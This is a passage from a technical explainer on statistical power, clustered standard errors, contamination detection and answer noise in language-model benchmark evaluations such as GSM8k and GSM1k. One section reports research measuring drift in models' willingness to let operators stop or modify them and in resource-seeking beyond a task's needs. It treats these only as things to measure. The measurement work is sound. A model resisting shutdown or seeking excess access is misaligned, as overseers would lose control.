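About 17 of the 100 teams would find a significant gap, and their gaps would average 7.6 points. The other 83 would average 2.1 points. The average across all 100 is still 3 points, so the measurements are unbiased. The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant ones. If each team had written 1,000 items, about 43 would find a significant gap, and those gaps would average 4.5 points.

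In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) measured this effect by simulating many clinical trials with a known difference between two treatments (half a standard deviation in the main case) and keeping only the significant results. The table shows the average significant estimate as a multiple of the true difference, and how many significant results pointed in the wrong direction.

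| Power | Average significant estimate ÷ true difference | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.12 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.41 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 0% |

When power was below 30%, fewer than 5% of the significant positive estimates were within 25% of the true value. The same arithmetic applies to test scores as to trials. In the 1,000-item example above, power is 43% and significant estimates exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.5, which is between the simulated factors for 40% and 50% power.

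Other researchers often report a different measure of exaggeration, the type M (magnitude) error. It is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, with both measured in standard deviations. Jaksic and colleagues point out that this ratio can exceed 1 even without selection, because taking absolute values turns negative estimates into positive ones. In one case with 10% power, the ratio was about 3.5 for the significant results and 1.4 for all results.

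Small samples and noisy measurements often produce large estimates, even when the true effect is small. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to find a significant result more impressive because it came from a small study, which had little chance of finding anything. Loken and Gelman named this fallacy "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

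Zhang and colleagues published all 63 of their gaps, significant or not, so their table as a whole does not have this bias. Quoting only the significant gaps introduces it, and quoting only the largest has a similar effect. Yi-6B-Chat's 8.0-point gap, for example, is probably partly luck.

### Power in earlier language research

In 2020, Card and colleagues drew language researchers' attention to power analysis. At that time, a typical paper introduced a new model and claimed a small improvement over the previous best on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Card and colleagues collected 57 such claims from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test.

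They could not rerun the models, so they estimated the power of each comparison from other published results, by predicting the likely size of the improvement and how often the old and new models would agree on an item. By this estimate, only 46% of the claims came from comparisons with at least 80% power, and about 51% would have been significant.

The smallest tests were the least able to detect the improvements claimed on them. WNLI had 147 items and a minimum detectable improvement of 5.3 points, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. MRPC had 1,725 items, but the best models already scored 92%, and the average claimed improvement was only 0.6 points, below the minimum detectable improvement of 1.6. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring MRPC, along with SST-2, which had a similar problem. The larger tests were mostly adequate. QNLI, with 5,463 items, had a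 minimum detectable improvement of 0.55 points and an average claimed improvement of 1.3 points.

These figures are for paired comparisons. For unpaired comparisons, Card and colleagues found that the minimum detectable improvement rose from 1.6 to 2.4 points on MRPC and from 0.56 to 1.2 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 8,862 questions. A comparison between a public set and a set of new items is always unpaired, so it has the same disadvantage.

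They also found low power in other kinds of evaluation. In studies where people rated generated text, the most common design had 100 items and three raters per item. With typical variation between raters and items, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect an improvement of one point on BLEU, the standard automatic score.

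Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation when no simple formula fits. The researcher assumes a true effect, generates thousands of artificial data sets of the planned size, runs the intended test on each and counts how often the result is significant. In one of their examples, a new model is 2 points better than the old one and the two agree on 90% of items. With 500 items, the test has about 25% power, and the statistically significant improvements average 1.9 times the true size. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and they average 1.1 times the true size.

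They advise against calculating power from the study's own result. A gap that only just reaches significance gives a calculated power of about 50%, whatever the size of the sets, so the calculation only restates the p-value. To judge whether a fresh set was large enough, a reader should choose a gap that would matter in practice and look up the power for that gap.

### Power in tests for contamination

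Researchers can also investigate overfitting by looking for signs that a model saw particular items in training. Detectors of this kind usually examine the probabilities a model assigns to an item's text, which tend to be higher for familiar text. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how much statistical power such detectors have. If a detector finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean, or the detector may have examined too few items to reveal contamination.

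Their calculation has the same form as the one for gaps. Let α be the fraction of benchmark items that the model saw. Let e be the difference between the detector's average score on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

items needed ≈ ( 2.49 / (α × e) )²

A detector with an e of 0.5 could detect contamination in a sample of 1,000 items only if the model had seen at least 16% of them. With 100 items, the model would have to have seen at least 50%. If e is only 0.1, a sample of 500 items is too small to detect contamination even if the model saw every item.

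The formula assumes that the researcher knows exactly how the detector scores unseen items. In practice, researchers estimate this baseline from a limited set of unseen items, which limits what they can detect in the same way that a fixed public set does. In their first experiment, Shihab and colleagues compared five detectors with 250 unseen items. For two of the detectors, no number of benchmark items would have given 80% power to detect contamination of 20%.

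They then checked the predictions on three publicly released models, mixing texts from the models' training data with texts from outside it. The predicted power closely followed the observed power for six combinations of model and text source, with R² (the share of the variation the predictions explain) between 0.83 and 0.98. But the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a classifier could tell them apart without using the model. The results therefore support the power calculation but do not show that the detectors identified memorisation.

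Shihab and colleagues fixed this problem in a later experiment. They split texts from a single source at random, trained a small model on half of them and tested whether a detector could find a 20% share of seen texts. They did this for 12 combinations of six models and two sources, and nine passed their main validity checks. For those nine, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for 80% power, but the actual power was lower in every case, ranging from 1% to 74%.

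Simulating the actual test worked much better than using the formula. The simulation gave no sample size for one combination, the one where the formula's choice had 1% power. For the other eight, it gave sample sizes of 30 to 120 items, with power between 78.5% and 92%. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the formula failed because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples and because their test was conservative, but they did not separate the two causes.

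This failure is much less likely in gap calculations that use hundreds of right-or-wrong answers, unless the model scores near 100%, where the simple formula also gives results that are too optimistic. A researcher planning a fresh set of 200 items for strong models should simulate the test before settling on that size.

Researchers can sometimes detect less contamination with a detector than by measuring the gap between scores on the original and fresh items. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems it hasn't seen and all of the problems it has. With 1,000 fresh items, researchers could reliably detect the gap only if the model had seen at least a fifth to a quarter of GSM8k's test problems. The detector with an e of 0.5 reaches the same power when the model has seen 16% of them.

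The comparison has limits because a detector measures exposure, while a gap measures the effect of exposure on the score. The later experiment also used only models with up to 410 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones. A researcher needs items known to be in the model's training data, and similar items known not to be, to calculate e. Outsiders rarely have these for a closed model, but they can still test it on a fresh set.

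## Items that are not independent of one another

The sample sizes so far are based on items drawn independently from the pool. In practice, items often come in groups, and a model that gets one item in a group right tends to get the others right too. A thousand grouped items therefore carry less information than a thousand independent ones, and the usual formula gives a standard error that is too small. Bowyer and colleagues cite correlations between questions as one reason to distrust the usual intervals.

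Test items form groups in several ways. A reading test has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. A multilingual test repeats each question in many languages. Researchers also generate variants from templates, as in GSM-Symbolic, or paraphrase one question several times. Even items that people write one at a time form groups, because each writer tends to reuse the same settings, sentence patterns and traps.

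### The clustered standard error

The remedy is to treat the group as the unit that chance draws. Miller borrows a formula for this from the social sciences, and it simplifies to

clustered standard error = √( D₁² + D₂² + … + D_G² ) / n

where n is the number of items, G is the number of groups, and D for a group is the sum of its items' deviations from the overall score. Errors in different groups tend to cancel, but errors within a group add up before the formula squares them. If every group has one item, the result is the usual standard error. If all the items in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single item.

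For example, suppose ten writers contribute ten items each, and a model solves 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of them, or 80% overall. Each writer's D is the number solved minus 8. The squares of D add up to 24, so the clustered standard error is √24/100, or 4.9 points. The usual formula gives 4.0 points.

The clustered standard errors of the public and fresh scores combine into the standard error of the gap just as the usual ones do.

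### The design effect

The clustered formula uses test results, which a researcher planning a fresh set does not have yet. The researcher must instead guess the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group.

Let v be the variance of one result. The sum of m results from one group has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items adds a covariance of ρv. Independent items would give only mv. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

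design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. If 20 writers produce 50 items each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 1,000 items are as informative as about 290 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between writers. At that correlation, a model that solves 80% of items overall has a true accuracy that varies from writer to writer with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

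The table shows the effect of dividing 1,000 items among more writers, with ρ fixed at 0.05. The last column gives the minimum detectable gap between these items and GSM8k's 1,319 problems at 80% accuracy, treating the GSM8k problems as independent.

| Writers | Items each | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 | 7.3 points |
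| 50 | 20 | 1.95 | 513 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.20 | 833 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |

Asking the same 20 writers for more items helps little, because however many they write, the set is never worth more than 20/0.05 = 400 independent items. Exceeding that limit requires more writers.

Uneven group sizes increase the design effect. When sizes differ, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of items. If one of the 20 writers produces 240 items and the others produce 40 each, m is 88 and the design effect is 5.35, so the set is equivalent to about 187 independent items.

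### How strongly real items cluster

Miller calculated both standard errors for three published tests, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has grade-school maths problems in several languages. The last column follows from his ratios.

| Test | Items | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
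|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Each ratio compares standard errors, so the design effect is its square, which is about 9.3 for DROP. If all the groups within each test were the same size, these ratios would imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. RACE-H also has only three or four questions per passage, which limits the increase in its standard error. Miller concludes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models probably gives confidence intervals that are too narrow for reading tests.

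Items by the same writer have less in common than questions about the same passage, so their correlation is probably much lower. The 0.05 in the worked example is an assumption, and a researcher should try several values.

A statistical model can also estimate the correlation from results. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends a mixed model, a regression that gives each group and each question its own random shift in difficulty. The mixed model gives the same correction as Miller's formula when the correlation between items in the same group is the same for every pair and every group. When some groups are much more correlated than others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses one pooled correlation for all groups.

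A more serious weakness of the mixed model is that it can miss weak clustering. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted one to simulated right-or-wrong answers with weak clustering, the software estimated the variance between groups as zero. He instead calculated the clustered standard error directly from Miller's formula. Across three settings with 250 groups each, it averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the usual standard error.

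The simulation also shows how easy it is to use the wrong correlation in the design effect. Models for right-or-wrong answers often use an underlying continuous scale. In the mildest of the three settings, groups accounted for 30% of the variance on that scale, with about 12 questions per group. Entering 0.3 as ρ would give a design effect of 4.3, but the simulated standard errors imply one of about 2, because the correlation between the right-or-wrong results themselves was only about 0.08.

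### Writers and the GSM1k results

Items in a fresh set can easily be more strongly grouped by writer than those in the public set it copies, because its developers need hundreds of items quickly and often rely on a small, screened team. GSM1k's 44 writers produced an average of 27 problems each in the final set of 1,205. GSM8k's test portion contains only about a sixth of each writer's problems, if OpenAI chose it at random from the whole collection.

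Zhang and colleagues told writers not to reuse a problem setting, so someone who had written about a trip to the grocery store could not write another problem on the same premise. This probably weakened the grouping. The GSM8k examples that came with each task may have made the topics even more varied. Neither measure removes a writer's habits of phrasing, or a tendency to hide an irrelevant number in the question.

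Nobody outside Scale AI can measure what grouping remains. The paper's plan for releasing GSM1k describes 1,205 rows with a question column and an answer column, but no column for the writer. Readers can still estimate how an assumed correlation would affect the results. If the 44 writers contributed equally and the GSM8k problems are independent, a correlation of 0.05 between problems by the same writer gives GSM1k a design effect of 2.3. The z-score then falls from 4.1 to 3.2 for Yi-6B-Chat's 8.0-point gap, and from 3.2 to 2.4 for Phi-2's 6.3-point gap.

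Both gaps remain significant. Phi-2's gap would lose significance at a correlation of about 0.12, and Yi-6B-Chat's at about 0.26, which seems implausibly high for problems that share only an author. At a correlation of 0.05, weaker gaps, those with an original z-score below about 2.5, would no longer be significant.

If a few prolific writers happened to write hard problems, most models would do worse on the fresh set. The models' agreement would then look like independent evidence of overfitting, even though it all came from the same few writers.

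A fresh set has to stand in for problems by GSM8k's writers, and a different team of 44 writers would have produced a different average difficulty. The clustered standard error includes that variation. Some researchers might object that the writers are not a random sample of anything and should not be treated as one. That objection would be reasonable only if the question were how well a model does on problems by these 44 people.

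Developers can avoid this uncertainty with very little effort if they plan for it. They should record who wrote each item, which examples the writer saw, and any template or source passage used, and publish these labels with the items. They can use code numbers instead of names to keep the writers anonymous. They should also publish each model's result on every item, because the labels are useless with only total scores.

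### Resampling whole groups

With labels and item-level results, a researcher can calculate an interval for the gap without any formula:

1. Draw as many writers as the fresh set has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the items of each writer drawn.
2. Calculate the model's score on the resulting items.
3. Do the same for the public set with its own groups, or with single items if it has no labels, and subtract the fresh score from the public score.
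4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Drawing single items from the fresh set would break up the groups and give roughly the usual interval, which is too narrow. Miller similarly advises researchers who estimate variances from part of a test to sample whole groups.

When groups are nested inside larger groups, the researcher should resample the largest ones. For example, if each writer made several templates and each template produced several items, the researcher should resample writers. MGSM is more complicated because each item belongs to both a problem and a language. Miller groups items by problem, which gives the uncertainty for the languages tested but does not include the chance that other languages would have been harder.

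All these methods are unreliable with few groups, because they estimate the variance between groups from those groups alone. The estimate is noisy and, on average, too low, since the groups' own mean is closer to them than the true mean is. With a single writer, the items' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. Resampling fails in the same way, because it can only draw from the writers in the sample.

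The clustered formula gives too many false alarms when there are few groups. If the groups are equal in size and their totals are roughly normally distributed, a test of a single score at a nominal 5% level, using this formula and the usual cutoff of 1.96, gives a false alarm about 7% of the time with 20 groups, 10% with 10 and 15% with 5.

A simple correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1) and replaces 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. In the example with ten writers, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 5.2 points and the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26, so the margin is 11.7 points, compared with 7.8 from the usual formula.

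*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a 2026 paper on planning the precision of language model tests, cites two more careful methods for unequal groups. Bell and McCaffrey (2002) reduce the bias in the standard error, and Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008) improve on the ordinary bootstrap. Neither method can make up for having only three or four writers.

### Personality and trait questionnaires

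Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires made for people. These are the hardest case for a fresh-item test because they have few items per trait. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), for example, covers five traits with 44 items, or about nine per trait. For a typical item, the respondent rates from 1 to 5 how far a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is reserved" applies.

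Overfitting takes a different form on a questionnaire with no correct answers. A model that has read about the questionnaire may reproduce a profile from the psychological literature or give the answers that make a good impression. The gap is then the difference in average rating between the old and new items. This difference can be positive or negative, so only a two-sided test makes sense.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that 21 models had been exposed to four questionnaires on personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits. When they blanked out an item's key word, the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When they asked for an item by its number, the models' text was on average no closer to the original than a plain description of the trait would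 be (similarity 0.31 against 0.32). GPT-5 scored 0.56, which is much better evidence of recall.

The models did best at matching items to traits, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.2 for guessing among five traits. Many could also choose answers that produced a requested trait score. GPT-5 missed its targets by 0.1 points on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for random answers. Han and colleagues count both abilities as contamination, but neither requires remembering the questionnaire. A model that understands English can tell that "reserved" has to do with extraversion.

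Their confidence intervals come from three runs of each test, so they reflect error from sampling answers but not from choosing items. The study also does not establish how much contamination changes a model's trait scores. A fresh questionnaire could show this if its items measured the same trait. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that reworded and newly generated items may capture a trait poorly, and that researchers rarely check.

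Even a well-made fresh scale gives a wide interval. Suppose a model rates ten new extraversion items 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 5, 4, 3, 4 and 4, after the researcher reverse-scores the items that describe introverts. The mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 0.92, so the standard error is 0.92/√10, or 0.29. With ten items, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.26, and the 95% interval is 3.8 ± 0.66, or about 3.1 to 4.5.

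If the public scale also has ten items with the same spread, the standard error of the gap is 0.41. The gap must then exceed about 0.86 rating points to be significant, and the true gap must be about 1.2 points for the test to have 80% power. Ratings span only 4 points, so such a test can detect only very large changes in the model's apparent personality.

If the model gives every item the same rating, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width even with the t distribution. The same problem occurs with a perfect score on a small test. The Wilson interval doesn't help with ratings because it applies only to right-or-wrong results.

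Researchers often add paraphrases to get more data. Six versions of each of the ten items produce 60 ratings, and an analysis that treats them as independent gives a margin of about 0.23 points. But if ratings of the same item's paraphrases have a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.7, or 4.5, and the 60 ratings provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The correct margin is about 0.57, slightly smaller than it would be without paraphrases. Paraphrasing averages out quirks of wording but adds no new content about the trait.

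Some errors affect a whole questionnaire at once. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes several found in earlier studies. One study found that rewording the prompt could give the same model an effectively opposite profile. If every item uses the same prompt, the prompt's effect is common to all of them, and adding items does not reduce it. Another found that as models answered more items, their ratings moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The fresh and public scales should therefore present the same number of items per conversation, or present each item in a new conversation, because a difference in length could produce a gap on its own.

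A fresh questionnaire can also miss real distortion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) identifies transparency as a weakness of human questionnaires, meaning that an item's wording reveals what it measures. If a model picks the flattering answer for this reason, it will do the same on new items that are equally transparent, and the gap between its scores on the old and new items will be close to zero.

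### Paraphrased questions in a test for disposition drift

Kaplan (2026) handles paraphrases more carefully in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to let an operator stop or modify it. The study compares versions of a model rather than public and fresh items, but it has the same problem of many wordings of a few questions.

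Two of Kaplan's three question sets have 30 base questions each, which he calls stems, with six paraphrases per stem. Each model version answers every paraphrase twice, so it gives 360 answers per set. A second language model classifies each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan pairs the two versions' answers to each paraphrase, then calculates the confidence interval for the difference by resampling whole stems 10,000 times.

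For six comparisons on one question set, the design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. Kaplan describes the design effect as a multiple of the variance in the text, but as a widening of the interval in a table caption. The published intervals are consistent with a multiple of the variance. At a design effect of 3.0, the 360 answers give as much information as 120 independent ones, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.18.

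He uses the conventional error rates, a two-sided 5% level for each comparison and 80% power. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that started lower. He estimates that detecting a 5-point change in those models would take 50 to 140 stems. When he finds no change, he reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval and compares it with a margin of 5 points. He acknowledges that he did not fix this margin before measuring.

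Kaplan also checked the method by comparing two sets of answers from the same version. On one question set, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. This is a good check on answer sampling error, but it can't test the choice of stems, because both sets of answers come from the same stems.

A preliminary run suggested how much that choice can matter. With only a few stems on self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), harmful training appeared to lower the aligned rate by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. Because Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study partly on the basis of this result, he wrote 30 new stems for it, and the estimate fell to 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. He notes that estimates selected this way normally shrink somewhat.

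He applies the same reasoning to a well-known test of whether narrow training makes models broadly misaligned, which uses eight questions. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Researchers can collect 4,000 answers by asking each question 500 times, but they still have only eight independent questions.

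## Random answers, temperature and test settings

Asking the same eight questions 500 times each reduces only answer sampling error, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. A model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

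A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

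### Splitting the variance

Let x be the probability that a model solves a particular item. It is close to 1 for items the model finds easy and close to 0 for items it finds hard, and its average over the pool is p. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single right-or-wrong result into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of x + average of x(1 − x)

The variance of x produces item sampling error, because a different draw of items would have a different average x. The average of x(1 − x) produces answer sampling error, because the result on an item is still uncertain after the item is chosen. The two parts add up to p(1 − p), because the variance of x is the average of x² minus p², and the average of x(1 − x) is p minus the average of x².

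The usual standard error includes both the noise from the choice of test items and the noise from random answers. A researcher needs to know how much each contributes only when deciding whether to collect several answers per item, since that reduces just the noise from random answers.

Miller works through a case in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the model solves half the items on average. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, which add up to the familiar 1/4 for a score of 50%. If the model answers each item K times and the researcher averages the results, the variance of the score over n items is

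( 1/12 + 1/(6K) ) / n

Sampling two answers per item removes a third of the variance, four removes half and six removes five-ninths. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, because the variance of 1/12 from the items remains. Miller advises repeating answers until the variance from their randomness is much smaller than the variance from the items, after which further repeats have little effect.

If the model gives its answer in a single token, as in a multiple-choice test, the researcher can score each item by the probability of the correct token, which removes answer sampling error. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers, as on GSM8k. Many providers also don't reveal token probabilities. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested 105 model setups, and only 46 exposed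 these probabilities.

### Why a lower temperature does not remove the noise

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of random answers, even if it seems to take less compute than other methods. The exception is when the researcher wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and x is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always solves the items with x above 0.5 and never solves the others. Its answers no longer vary, but the variance of x rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per item, the total variance is 1/4 at temperature 0 and at temperature 1. Averaging repeated answers to each item can reduce it toward 1/12 at temperature 1 but has no effect at temperature 0.

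Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model averages 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The variance of x rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The measured amount of overfitting can also depend on temperature. If exposure to a true-or-false item raises the probability of a correct answer from 45% to 55%, the model's expected score on that item rises by 10 points at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model goes from always answering wrong to always answering right. If exposure raises the probability from 60% to 90%, the expected score rises by 30 points at temperature 1 and not at all at temperature 0. So gaps measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable.

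### How much of the noise comes from answers

Miller calculated these shares from an assumed spread of difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured them on real tests using paired comparisons of two models, and calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. The data cover more than 100,000 pairs of models in different settings, with millions of results on individual questions.

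At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answer noise was usually larger than item noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times, and the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. It was only about a sixth for two versions of a model that were trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

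Wang attributes this to the similarity of current models, which developers train on similar data with similar methods. Pairing therefore cancels most of the item noise, but not the random part of each model's answers.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, answer noise was larger than item noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total noise was similar. Miller's example predicts this shift from answer noise to item noise. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not account for grouped items.

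For HumanEval, the programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates the effect of pairing and averaging for typical models that solve about half the problems:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
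| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging and pairing remove different parts of the noise, so each helps most when the researcher also uses the other.

### What averaging gains on a fresh set

Public and fresh items aren't paired, so only the first two rows apply when comparing them. If someone wrote 164 new problems to match HumanEval, averaging over unlimited answers per problem would reduce the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8. The true gap would still need to be about 11 points for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 15 points with a single answer per problem.

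Wang's description of item difficulty explains the size of this gain. On real tests, the values of x approximately follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. The distribution is U-shaped because a model solves many items nearly always and many others almost never. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, so differences between items and randomness in the answers each contribute half of the total variance. Averaging can therefore remove at most half the variance of an unpaired gap, which reduces the standard error by at most 29%.

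The table applies this to the 1,205 problems in GSM1k and the 1,319 in GSM8k, for a model that solves 80% of each and answers every problem the same number of times.

| Answers per item | Variance left, evenly spread difficulty | Variance left, U-shaped difficulty | Minimum detectable gap, U-shaped difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 3.5 points |
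| 8 | 42% | 56% | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 50% | 3.2 points |

Sampling four answers per item takes little effort and gives a modest gain, lowering the minimum detectable gap to 3.5 points. Reaching that gap with one answer per item would take about 4,600 fresh problems. Sampling repeated answers on the public set also reduces part of the error in the public score, which extra fresh problems cannot do.

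This requires running the public set again. If a researcher collects repeated answers only on the fresh problems and takes a single-answer public score from a published report, the minimum detectable gap can't fall below 3.8 points.

### What repeated runs miss

Researchers sometimes run a model several times on the same test and report the variation between the scores as the margin of error. That margin leaves out item sampling error, because every run uses the same items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, for calculating its confidence intervals this way.

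In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and the first gets 50 right and the second 52. Every rerun would give the same scores, so the variation between runs is zero. But the number of right answers has a standard deviation of about 5 from one draw of questions to another, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better. The variation between runs would be enough to judge the lead by only if those 100 questions were all that mattered, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

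A larger invented example shows the size of the mistake for a fresh set. A model answers 1,000 items four times each. It solves 500 of them every time, 200 three times, 100 twice, 100 once and 100 never, for a score of 72.5%. The possible calculations give very different standard errors:

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One answer per item | 1.41 points |
| Four answers, from the variation between item averages | 1.09 points |
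| Four answers, treated as 4,000 independent items | 0.71 points |
| Four answers, from the variation between runs | 0.52 points |

The second row is correct for the four-answer score. The researcher averages the four results for each item, then applies the ordinary standard error formula to the 1,000 averages. Miller warns against the calculation in the third row because answers to the same item are not independent draws. This is the same mistake as ignoring groups, since each item's four answers form a group. The last row leaves out the choice of items, and it would approach zero with enough runs.

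The variation between a few overall scores is also a poor estimate of answer sampling error. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five answers each, estimates of the answer variance from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the results on individual items. Saving the item-level results therefore gives a much better estimate without requiring more answers.

Between two runs, an item with success probability x changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right with probability 2x(1 − x), so half the share of changed items estimates the answer variance. If 6% of results change between two runs of a model that scores 80%, the estimated answer variance is 0.03. The total variance per item is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so randomness in the answers accounts for about a fifth of it, and repeating the answers would add little precision.

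### Variation that remains at temperature 0

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a token's probability. A provider that processes many users' requests together may add the numbers in a different order from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

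Zhang and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0 for reproducibility, but used the providers' default settings for closed models. Their standard prompt also adds randomness, because it begins with five solved examples drawn at random from GSM8k's training set, with a new draw for each problem.

Two versions of their paper give a rough idea of how far scores can move. Gemma-7B solved 54.1% of the GSM8k test problems in the early version and 51.9% in the later one, both at temperature 0. Eight other open models also scored lower the second time, by up to 1.2 points. Between versions, the team raised the limit on answer length. This should usually help a model, but it can also hurt, because the scoring software takes the last number in the response and a model that keeps writing may add another number after its answer. New examples or software changes could also explain the drops, so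 they don't cleanly measure randomness at temperature 0.

The usual standard error already includes random changes that affect each item separately, such as rounding or the draw of examples, but not the effect of a setting that applies to every item.

### Prompts and answer formats

A fresh-item test uses the same prompt for both sets, so a prompt that lowers both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. To check this in practice, Zhang and colleagues also ran their models with an alternative prompt, which has eight fixed examples from outside GSM8k and asks for the final answer in a slightly different form.

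The average gap across the 63 models in the later version was 2.1 points with the standard prompt and 1.5 with the alternative. Individual gaps changed more, with an average absolute change of 1.9 points, and 13 changed by 3 points or more.

| Model | Gap, standard prompt | Gap, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
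| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −3.8 | 0.1 |

With the standard prompt, 17 models have a significant positive gap in a two-sided test. With the alternative prompt, 12 do, and only five models are on both lists: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, Command, Xwin-Math-13B and Phi-1.5. Low power explains part of the disagreement, since a test on GSM1k often misses a true gap of 3 points. Still, a significant gap under one prompt is weaker evidence about a particular model than the p-value makes it appear. Zhang and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the same families tend to show overfitting under both prompts.

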